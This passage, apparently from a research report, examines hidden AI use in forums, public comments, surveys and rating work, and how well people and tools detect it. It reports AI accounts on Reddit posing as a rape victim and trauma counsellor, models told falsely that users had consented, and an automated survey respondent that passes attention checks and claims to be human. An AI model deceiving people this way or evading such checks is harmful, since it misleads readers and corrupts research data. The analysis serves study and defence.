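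The researchers concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people, but the comparison may exaggerate the gap. They dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts because the posters had deleted them. If the three groups were about equal in size, the table implies roughly 70 deltas, which is 15% of the 478 remaining posts but 6.6% of all 1,061. The Decoder's totals give 7.7%. Both of these lower rates are still more than double the human rate. It is unclear whether the human rate also excludes deleted posts. If it does, counting them would lower that rate too.

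The human replies also included careless ones, while each AI reply was the best of 16 candidates. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing the AI with experienced members who had each earned at least 30 deltas. The personalised AI had a higher success rate than about 98% of them.

A delta awarded for an invented survivor's story reflects the success of the lie as much as the quality of the argument. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) provides better evidence on persuasion without relying on secret accounts. It reports controlled experiments with 16,088 conversations, in which frontier models changed political attitudes more than expert human persuaders did.

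The Zurich experiment does not show whether detection would have protected anyone. To test that, the researchers would have had to tell some posters that they were arguing with an AI and compare how many deltas they awarded with how many were awarded by posters who weren't told.

### The ethics dispute

The researchers argued that people had to be unaware of the experiment, because real manipulators wouldn't announce themselves. They apologised for breaking the forum's rules but said the subject was important enough to justify it. Before the experiment, a university ethics committee had given them non-binding advice to inform participants as much as possible and to comply fully with the platform's rules.

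The moderators filed a complaint objecting to the profiling of members and the invented identities. They also alleged that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments the committee had authorised to personalised ones without consulting it again. The university formally warned the lead researcher but considered the risks minimal and declined to oppose publication. Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

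The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum, without deceiving anyone. That method works well for comparing arguments, but it can't show how people respond when they believe they are talking to a person. The researchers had a real reason to hide the AI, but a much weaker one for letting it pose as a rape victim or for not asking the moderators, who say they would have refused. The Decoder also reports that the researchers falsely told the models that users had given informed consent, and instructed them not to worry about ethics.

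In Horizons' interview *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst noted that a participant could have been humiliated or "triggered by something the AI says". Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports a longer-term worry from the research director of a Cornell University lab that studies online communities. She asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. That harm is plausible, but nobody appears to have measured it.

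### How Reddit moderators decide

Researchers interviewed fifteen moderators in 2023 for *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, including two from r/ChangeMyView whom they rated as having low concern about AI. One of the two said that suspicious posts often read very differently from the same person's replies to other members.

Twelve of the fifteen moderators looked for patterns in the content, such as particular phrases. Six considered the account's details and past behaviour. Four noticed when a post broke with the forum's usual style, and four used their knowledge of the subject to spot errors. Six pasted posts into detection software, though one from r/ChangeMyView didn't fully trust it and always tried to talk to the member first.

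Comparing a post with the same person's other writing is a sensible check, because it doesn't penalise someone who always writes formally. It works best on people who use a chatbot only some of the time. The Zurich accounts would have been harder to catch this way, since models wrote everything they posted.

Most of the moderators were confident in their methods and unaware that those methods might be biased. The interviews can't show how accurate the moderators were. Moderators seldom find out whether they were right, and the Czech experiment suggests that people learn little without that feedback. Seven moderators said that AI posts had declined after their forums introduced rules, but some members may just have got better at hiding their use of AI.

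*Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026) gives a rough idea of how hard it is to tell when people have used AI to alter their own posts. Readers, who could also answer "don't know", recognised 43.0% of the AI-altered posts and 67.3% of the human ones, and labelled about 22% of the human posts AI. If one post in ten were AI-altered, about 18% of these readers' "AI" labels would be correct. Readers gave a wrong "definitely" answer on 10.6% of the AI-altered posts and 5.1% of the human ones.

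Telling Claude Sonnet 4.6 not to sound like AI didn't make the posts it altered harder to recognise. Readers recognised 52.6% of them, slightly more than the model's average of 48.9% across all prompts.

### Stack Overflow and the wrongly accused

At Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, volunteer moderators and the company that runs the site disagreed about evidence. The moderators had banned ChatGPT answers in December 2022, a few days after the chatbot's release, because people could produce plausible wrong answers much faster than volunteers could check them.

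In May 2023 the company sharply restricted moderators' power to remove posts or suspend users for suspected AI use. It said the moderators' detection tools had an alarmingly high false positive rate, and that suspensions of people who had posted little or nothing before had risen dramatically. Moderators went on strike in June, saying that they did not rely on detectors alone and that the new rules left them almost unable to act. The strike ended in August, after the two sides agreed on what evidence moderators could use.

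Both sides had a reasonable case. Detectors in early 2023 were often very inaccurate, and newcomers had no earlier answers to cite in their defence. But suspensions of newcomers would also rise if many people joined to post chatbot answers, so the rise alone doesn't show that the accusations were false. To settle the question, the company would have needed a sample of suspended users whose authorship it could verify independently.

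Stack Overflow's moderators worried mostly about bad answers, and a programmer can often test an answer by running the code. Testing is slow, but it doesn't require accusing anyone of lying about who wrote the answer.

### Wikipedia's rules in 2026

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have moved towards this kind of check. Their guideline of 24 November 2025, quoted by Willison (2025), only told people not to generate new articles from scratch. According to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, editors then began to receive more reports about AI text than they could handle. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that they adopted a stricter rule on 20 March 2026, with overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors.

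Wikipedia's new rule bans using language models to generate or rewrite article content, with two exceptions reproduced in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). Editors may accept basic copy-edits to their own writing if they review them and the model adds no content of its own, and they may use a model to translate articles from other languages. English Wikipedia also bans generative AI in the discussions where editors settle disagreements, according to *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*.

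The March rule covers wording as well as ideas, so enforcing it would seem to require editors to recognise AI prose. According to the guideline, however, some people naturally write like a language model, and stylistic signs alone are not enough to justify sanctions. Editors should consider whether the text complies with Wikipedia's content policies and look at the writer's other recent edits.

A separate, narrower deletion rule from August 2025 lets administrators delete a page without the usual discussion if it contains evidence that nobody reviewed a model's output. The evidence can be a chatbot's remark to its user left in the text, or references that don't exist. Other people can check this evidence, as they can with the invented references that conference organisers searched for.

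Someone who generates an accurate article with AI and checks every source will get past these rules. Wikipedia can probably accept this, because it objects to AI text mainly because the text often breaks its content policies, for example by making claims that the cited sources don't support. On r/ChangeMyView, a well-sourced comment from a fake person would still deceive the reader it was meant to persuade.

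### Comments to a Medicaid agency

Officials face a similar problem when they ask the public for comments. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, tested a US federal website collecting comments on Idaho's proposed changes to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. He fine-tuned GPT-2 on earlier comments about Medicaid and had a program submit 1,001 generated comments over four days. The generated comments made up 55.3% of the 1,810 the website received. He then told the agency what he had done and withdrew the comments.

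Weiss also asked 108 people recruited online to tell the generated comments from real ones after practising on easier examples. They identified the generated comments correctly 49.6% of the time. The participants were not officials, and someone who reads Medicaid comments for a living might have done better. GPT-2 is also very old, but later models can write more relevant comments and imitate a wider range of people.

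The submission test is more useful than the reading test. The website accepted every comment from one student's program, so an agency could have discovered the problem from how the comments arrived, without judging their text.

### Emails to state legislators

In 2020 Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University sent more than 32,000 emails from invented constituents to about 7,000 US state legislators. The emails argued for positions on six subjects, including guns, health care and education. Students wrote some of them, and GPT-3 wrote the rest. Legislators' offices replied to 17.3% of the human-written emails and 15.4% of the AI-written ones, according to results published in 2023.

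The 1.9-percentage-point gap in reply rates was statistically significant but small, and the rates were almost identical for letters about guns and health care. Kreps and Kriner took this as a sign that legislators could barely tell AI-written letters from human-written ones.

A reply rate is an indirect measure of detection. An assistant who suspects that an AI wrote an email may still answer it, because ignoring a real voter is worse than replying to a machine, and may ignore a human email because it is boring. The experiment shows that AI emails were answered nearly as often as the students' emails, which is what a campaign would care about, but it doesn't show what staff would have said if asked who wrote each one.

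No real constituent had sent any of the emails, whether they were written by AI or by students. Even a perfect detector of AI prose would have passed all the students' emails as genuine.

### The campaign at Southern California's air agency

The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air pollution in and around Los Angeles. In June 2025 its board voted 7 to 5 against rules meant to shift sales from gas furnaces and water heaters towards electric ones. The Los Angeles Times later reported that more than 20,000 comments opposing the rules had come through CiviClick, a company that advertises AI-assisted advocacy campaigns. Agency staff contacted a small number of the supposed senders, and some reportedly said they knew nothing about the comments.

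An AI-text detector couldn't distinguish a legitimate campaign from a fraudulent one, because the difference is whether people approved the messages sent in their names. If they did, the campaign resembles the form letters that advocacy groups have organised for decades, with AI making each one look different; otherwise, someone impersonated them. A handful of denials doesn't establish how many of the 20,000 comments lacked consent. It is also unclear whether the comments changed any votes, since businesses also organised opposition to the rules.

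Large-scale impersonation is possible without language models. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received about 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had submitted about 8.5 million, many in the names of real people who hadn't agreed to them. A 19-year-old student who supported net neutrality had submitted 7.7 million under invented names.

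Much of that text was repetitive, which helped investigators find it. Language models remove this clue by writing every comment differently, but each comment still needs a name, an email address or an account.

### Whether knowing that an AI wrote a text reduces its effect

Telling readers whether an AI or a human wrote a policy argument seems to have little effect on how much it persuades them. Isabel Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. Most readers believed the label they saw, but it made no significant difference to how far the message changed their views. This is consistent with the live debates above, where recognising GPT-4 did not protect people from its arguments.

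AI labels do affect what readers think of the writer. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* summarises 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants in which people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI. A forum that labels AI-assisted posts may therefore damage honest members' reputations without making readers much harder to persuade.

*Intellectual Humility as a Cognitive Filter for AI-Generated Health Misinformation* (Rządeczka, Wodziński and colleagues, 2026) argues that judging content matters more than identifying its source. The researchers gave 99 Polish students one of three GPT-4 dialogues about exercise and mental health. On a seven-point scale, students rated the accurate dialogue's credibility at 5.3 on average, and the two pseudoscientific ones at 3.7 and 3.4. Students who were more aware of the limits of their health knowledge were more sceptical of the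 pseudoscience, but no better at recognising that an AI was involved.

Only 33 students read each dialogue, and the experiment didn't vary who had written it, so it can't show that knowing the source is useless. The argument also applies much better to claims about exercise than to many of the Zurich comments. A reader can look up whether exercise "detoxifies the brain", but nobody on r/ChangeMyView could check whether an anonymous commenter had really counselled trauma patients. If that claim was important to the argument, learning that the commenter was a language model should have changed the reader's mind about it. Gallegos's messages argued for policies, so her result doesn't show how readers respond when a label exposes invented experience.

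A legislator who receives 500 letters about a bill learns more from how many constituents cared enough to write than from their arguments, which may repeat one another. Language models weaken that signal even when every sender is a real person, because a letter now takes seconds to write. Identifying the AI-written letters wouldn't restore it, since some people with strong opinions use AI, and people can sign a petition by hand without feeling strongly about it.

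### What false suspicion costs

At the accuracy measured in *TURING*, an agency that ignored every comment an ordinary reader judged to be AI-written would discard about 41% of the human-written ones. It might more often discard comments from people who write formally or in a second language. Officials could also use a vague suspicion of AI as an excuse to dismiss comments they dislike.

Detection software would make fewer mistakes than human readers about whether AI wrote a letter, but using it could still silence people. A tenant with poor English might ask a chatbot to write down her objection to an eviction rule. A detector could correctly flag her letter as AI-written, but the agency would be wrong to ignore the letter because the objection is real.

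Accusations also change how people argue. A moderator of political forums, interviewed in *There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing*, treated accusing another member of using AI as incivility. On Amazon, some reviewers use "AI-generated" as a generic complaint about shallow writing. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, 35.1% of the critical reviews of bestsellers about generative AI (only 13 of 37) voiced suspicion of AI use, compared with at most 5.7% in any other category. Those books may contain more AI text, or their subject may prompt readers to suspect it.

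Rules against public accusations, such as r/ChangeMyView's, protect honest members from false accusations, but they also stop members from learning that others share a suspicion. Private reports to moderators are a reasonable compromise, because moderators can see whether several people independently reported the same account and check its history before anyone accuses it in public.

### Checking identities and accounts

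An agency that wants to know whether people agreed to the comments in their names can ask them. It doesn't need to ask everyone. If a tenth of the comments in a large campaign were fraudulent and staff reached 50 randomly chosen senders, the chance of finding at least one fraud would be

$$1 - 0.9^{50} \approx 99.5\%$$

That assumes everyone they contact will answer honestly. In practice many people won't reply, and messages to invented addresses won't arrive, so staff should also treat a large number of undeliverable messages as a warning. Sending a confirmation link to each commenter's email address would be cheaper, though someone who controls thousands of addresses could defeat it.

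This check also tests something more useful than a detector does, which is whether a real person stands behind the message. The tenant's letter would pass even though a chatbot wrote it, and the emails that Kreps and Kriner's students wrote for people who didn't exist would fail.

Forums have a harder problem because anonymity is part of their value. A survivor of abuse may be willing to describe it on r/ChangeMyView only because nobody there knows who they are. A forum could ask an outside service to confirm that each account belongs to a different person without learning the person's name. That would have made it much harder for a small research team to run 34 accounts, but a verified person could still have posted a chatbot's made-up story as their own experience.

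Investigators can study how an account behaves without proof of who runs it. *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) examined which activity on a forum for AI agents had people or coordinated operators behind it. Four accounts had written 131,399 of the first 405,707 comments, or 32.4%. Without relying on prose style, the researchers could identify these accounts by counting comments, and then look for coordination in the time between their comments on the same posts.

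A patient operator can avoid such obvious signs. The Zurich team's surviving accounts averaged only about one post a day each and waited at least ten minutes before replying. Reddit still caught 21 of the 34 accounts, while no member is known to have challenged any of them. Platforms can see details that members can't, such as when an account was created and whether several accounts share a connection. But these signals can also flag real people, such as students in one building who share an internet address, so a platform that bans accounts based on them needs an appeal process.

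Moderators could combine this evidence with detection software. The Zurich accounts have an average of about 46 archived comments each, and the median comment is 226 words long, so a typical account left roughly 10,000 words to examine. If the software flagged most of an account's comments, a moderator could ask the owner about them privately before making a decision, as the r/ChangeMyView moderator did in 2023.

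## Human judgements used to train and study AI

AI companies pay contractors, whom they rarely meet, to write answers for a language model to imitate, or to compare two answers and choose the better one. The company typically trains a second model, called a *reward model*, to predict those choices, then adjusts the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. A contractor's choices can therefore affect answers to questions the contractor never saw.

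A click can't show whether a rater copied a chatbot's choice (see the background section). Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* that detectors that rely on writing style don't work on multiple-choice answers.

Ordinary quality checks can favour raters who copy a chatbot's answers. A company that asks several people to rate the same item may treat agreement as a sign of care, but two raters who copy the same chatbot will agree nearly every time. Copying also makes the AI look better than it is. If a model's verdicts match people's 70% of the time, but 30% of the "human" ratings secretly come from that model, the company will measure 79% agreement (0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 100%).

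AI ratings do harm when a buyer wrongly believes they are human, but using them isn't a problem in itself. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a set of reward models, openly used language models to label some of its comparisons, and its guidelines for human annotators also covered the use of language models, so anyone who uses that data knows how it was made.

### Crowd workers summarising medical abstracts

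*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) was an early attempt to measure hidden AI use. The researchers paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small tasks, $1 to condense a medical abstract to about 100 words. They received 46 summaries from 44 workers.

GPTZero detected only six of ten test summaries by ChatGPT, so the researchers trained their own classifier on ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts and on summaries that people had written for a study published in 2019. In tests, it was right 97% to 99% of the time. It labelled 21 of the workers' 46 summaries as AI-written at a threshold of 50% probability and 15 at a threshold of 98%, giving the headline estimate of 33% to 46%.

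The researchers also logged keystrokes and pasting, which the classifier didn't use. Workers typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled all five human, but five is too few to establish a low false positive rate. The pasted summaries provide better support for the classifier. Thirteen of them shared less than 10% of their text with the original abstract, so the workers had pasted something else, and the classifier flagged ten of these as AI-written.

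With so few summaries, the true share could be from about 20% to 60%. Summarising is also very easy for chatbots, so the estimate is weak evidence about other work.

*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), a larger follow-up on Prolific, estimated that about a third of 168 workers used AI when given no instructions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned 720 workers to nine versions of the task. Some versions asked workers not to use AI, directly or indirectly, and some made AI less convenient to use. The table shows the estimated share who used it.

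| | No obstacle | Abstract shown as an image | Copying and pasting disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request for human work | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request not to use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Combining a direct request with an obstacle cut AI use by almost half. Each group had only about 80 people, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

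Asking workers afterwards whether they had used AI was not a reliable check. Of the 31 workers who had left clear evidence of AI use, such as finishing implausibly fast, only 11 admitted it. Another 31 workers admitted using AI but had left no such evidence.

Screening for quality would have removed more human summaries than AI ones, because the AI summaries kept 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords and the human ones kept 31%. The AI summaries were also much more alike than the human ones, which is a serious problem for researchers who want to know how different people summarise.

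Veselovsky and colleagues also note that disabling paste discourages AI use but removes the paste log that helps to catch people who still use AI.

### Questionnaire answers from people and programs

Survey researchers have long asked participants to explain an answer in a sentence or two, because simple bots could click boxes but not write sensibly. In *Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence*, Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues (2023) tested whether this check still worked. They took the ten longest explanations from an earlier study about robots, such as why someone would or wouldn't buy a car from a robot salesman. ChatGPT wrote ten counterparts, which were reworded by a tool meant to make AI text sound human. The researchers asked 42 students in New Zealand, mostly in computer science, whether a person or an AI had written each of the 20 texts.

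The students were right 76% of the time. They caught 73% of the AI texts and wrongly flagged 21% of the human ones, which was better than ordinary readers did in *TURING*. The AI texts were written at a college reading level and the human texts at a level for 13- or 14-year-olds, which probably made them easier to tell apart. The students had also already read every text once to rate its quality. Even so, if one text in ten were AI-written, only about 28% of the texts students flagged at these rates would be AI-written.

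Seven detectors caught none of the humanized texts and wrongly flagged human-written texts in seven of 65 attempts. The humanizer only partly explains the misses, because the detectors had caught ChatGPT's original wording in just seven of 70 attempts. The texts averaged about 60 to 70 words, and the software dates from June 2023, so these results don't apply to current detectors.

By 2025 a program could complete an entire survey. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an automated respondent built on OpenAI's o4-mini model. Each run began with an invented person's age, education, income and other details, and Westwood repeated each main experiment 300 times with new invented people. The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which are questions with an obvious correct answer that researchers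 include to catch people who aren't reading. When respondents were told to give one answer if they were human and another if they were a language model, the program gave the human answer every time.

A check that AI passes this often is useless for detecting AI. If 95% of real participants pass, for example, a pass slightly raises the odds that the respondent is a program. Westwood did find some oddities, such as the program correctly naming 74.8% of US state capitals, which Westwood considers unrealistically high for a typical person.

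Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume that a coherent answer came from a human. The experiment supports that, but it can't show how often programs like this one take real surveys. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that the program only completed surveys it was given. To earn money on a site like Prolific, it would also need an account that had passed identity checks and built up a believable history. This distinction is sound, though one of the reply's five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it.

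Prolific also funded the best available estimate of how common such programs are. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports that Prolific's detection tool flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 survey companies, and about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. The flagged responses were of poor quality, so they probably came from older scripted bots. In a test with five AI programs, the tool caught all 125 surveys the programs completed and flagged none of the 124 completed by people. But Westwood notes that outsiders can't check the tool. A program designed to evade it might also go undetected.

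Participants who get help from a chatbot appear to be far more common than programs that answer on their own. Westwood cites a 2024 Prolific sample in which 34.3% of participants said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that 45% of participants in one Prolific study behaved in ways that could indicate AI use, though estimates varied by detection method.

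Cost may not limit the use of AI agents to complete surveys for long. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) had nine AI agents complete the same survey 40 times each. The three that ran entirely on the researchers' own computer cost only electricity, and the others cost between $0.04 and $1.81 per survey, while human participants had earned £0.75. Every agent failed at least one check, but no single check reliably caught all nine. The hardest to pass was a checkbox hidden from people, which caught one agent in every run but another in only 3% of runs.

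Rilla and colleagues found that written answers separated agents from people better than timing or ratings did. But they measured the distance between the average agent and the average human, not how often a researcher could classify a single answer correctly. Their 3,242 human participants also came from Prolific in late 2025, so some of the "human" answers may have had AI help.

### Contractors who rate ChatGPT's answers

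Mercor told the Wall Street Journal it had caught some of the contractors it supplies to AI developers using AI to rate AI outputs, according to Futurism. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that contractors who rate and criticise ChatGPT's answers were fired for using AI to do the work. One contractor said "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. Another admitted using AI and shared what appeared to be a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

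These are anonymous accounts from a few people, and no company appears to have published the share of its ratings that came from AI. Any count of dismissals would also miss raters who used AI without getting caught.

Mercor says that its contracts prohibit the use of language models, that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has used one, and that it invests in detection tools. It also makes contractors install time-tracking software. But according to an internal document that Cox obtained, the people who review other contractors' work may not use GPTZero or any other AI detector, because such tools "are not reliable". Reviewers look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work, and are instructed to judge the overall pattern instead of a single clue.

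That advice is sensible, and some people are very good at spotting AI writing, as Russell's experts showed. But nothing in the document suggests that the company measures its reviewers' accuracy. Contractors post examples in Slack channels and ask "Is this AI?", and one said that the answer is usually yes. Those answers are colleagues' opinions, so reviewers could confirm one another's mistakes without learning whether AI wrote the examples.

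The document also tells reviewers not to explain their suspicions, because contractors could then hide the signs of AI use. This may keep those signs useful for longer, but it means an honest contractor who writes formally cannot answer the accusation.

Even a perfect AI detector would accept bad ratings and survey answers if a person gave them. One contractor told Cox that they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes people who buy and sell Mechanical Turk identification numbers and answer surveys in a language they barely speak.

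### When a person has to sign off

Some rules let organisations use AI as long as a person assesses the result. The European Union's exemption from labelling AI-written news, for example, depends partly on human review. But an approval gives even less evidence than a rating of whether a person or an AI produced it, and an AI can write a detailed assessment as easily as a short one.

Suppose a careful person catches 80% of a model's serious errors, while another copy of the model catches 30% because it shares many of the same blind spots. If half the reviewers secretly give their reviews to the copy, the process catches 55% of the errors, though every review is recorded as human. A reviewer's signature still identifies someone to hold responsible after an accident, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone looked for the fault beforehand.

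Even reviewers who do the work themselves may add less independent judgement than expected if they see an AI's suggestion first. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 people labelled texts on subjective questions, some of them after seeing a model's suggestion. The suggestions made them more confident but no faster, and their labels moved strongly towards the model's. When the researchers used those labels to grade models, the F1 score for some categories rose by as much as 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1. Organisations can reduce this effect by having reviewers record their judgement before they see the AI's.

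### What each remedy assumes

An overseer who can't tell from the finished work which judgements came from an AI can try to watch how people do the work, or test whether the judgements contain anything a chatbot wouldn't have supplied.

| Remedy | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|
| Supervised room | People have no hidden device, and those who come in are similar to those who would work from home |
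| Record of the work | The record is genuine, and honest work looks different from copying |
| Questioning the rater | Someone who made the judgement can explain it better than someone who read a chatbot's reasons |
| Tasks with known answers | Careful people get them right and chatbots get them wrong |
| Comparison with other raters and a chatbot | People agree with one another in ways that the chatbot's answers don't predict |

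Supervising participants in person requires the least guesswork. Lebrun's students worked at partitioned desks on computers that could open only the questionnaire. Staff still had to check identities, because one student enrolled twice and denied having taken part before. The main drawback is cost, since a company with ten thousand contractors in many countries can't easily seat them all in a laboratory.

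Recording how raters type is a cheaper way to check whether they wrote their own assessments. Condrey (2026), of the company Writerslogic, reports in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification* that people slow down more at complicated passages when composing text than when copying it. The correlation between complexity and the time between keystrokes was 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and below 0.15 for copying. This difference could expose a rater who retypes a chatbot's assessment, but probably not one who rephrases it. The method doesn't work when raters answer by clicking, and workers may reasonably object to an employer logging their keystrokes.

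Questioning reviewers about their judgements works better for expert assessments than for quick ratings. A safety reviewer could learn good answers from a chatbot, so a manager should ask about work that left other evidence, such as test results.

Tasks with known answers need to be ones that current chatbots fail, so they go out of date as models improve, and matters of taste have no known answers. Testing against known answers works better for sign-off, because an organisation can plant faults in the work it sends for review and count how many each reviewer reports. If the planted faults resemble real ones, this measures whether the review works, whether a person or an AI did it.

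Zhang and colleagues propose a way to compare raters when nobody knows the right answers. Their method groups the questions by the answer a chatbot gave to each. Within each group, it calculates how often a rater agrees with a second rater on the same question, then subtracts how often the first rater's answer to one question matches the second rater's answer to a different one.

Suppose honest raters choose A on 70% of these questions, and any two of them agree 80% of the time on the same question. Their answers to different questions would match 0.7² + 0.3², or 58% of the time, so an honest rater scores 0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22. A rater who copies the chatbot always chooses A. That answer matches an honest rater's 70% of the time, whether the questions are the same or different, so the copier scores 0.70 − 0.70 = 0.

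An honest rater who shared all the chatbot's opinions would also score zero, so the score is a fair measure of what a rater adds to the data but poor evidence of cheating. The method works best when the company's chatbot is the same one the raters use, and it may miss people who form their own opinion and then blend it with the chatbot's. Zhang and colleagues tested it only on simulated cheats.

A company could also combine supervision with comparison, without accusing anyone. It could pay a random sample of its raters to work in a supervised room and give the same items to others at home. If the supervised ratings match a popular chatbot 70% of the time and the home ratings match it 79% of the time, the estimated share of copied ratings is

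$$\frac{79 - 70}{100 - 70} = 30\%$$

With 2,000 independent ratings in each group, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 22% to 38%. The estimate assumes that being watched doesn't otherwise change how people rate, and that people who copy use that chatbot and always follow it. If they sometimes use a different chatbot, the true share is probably higher.
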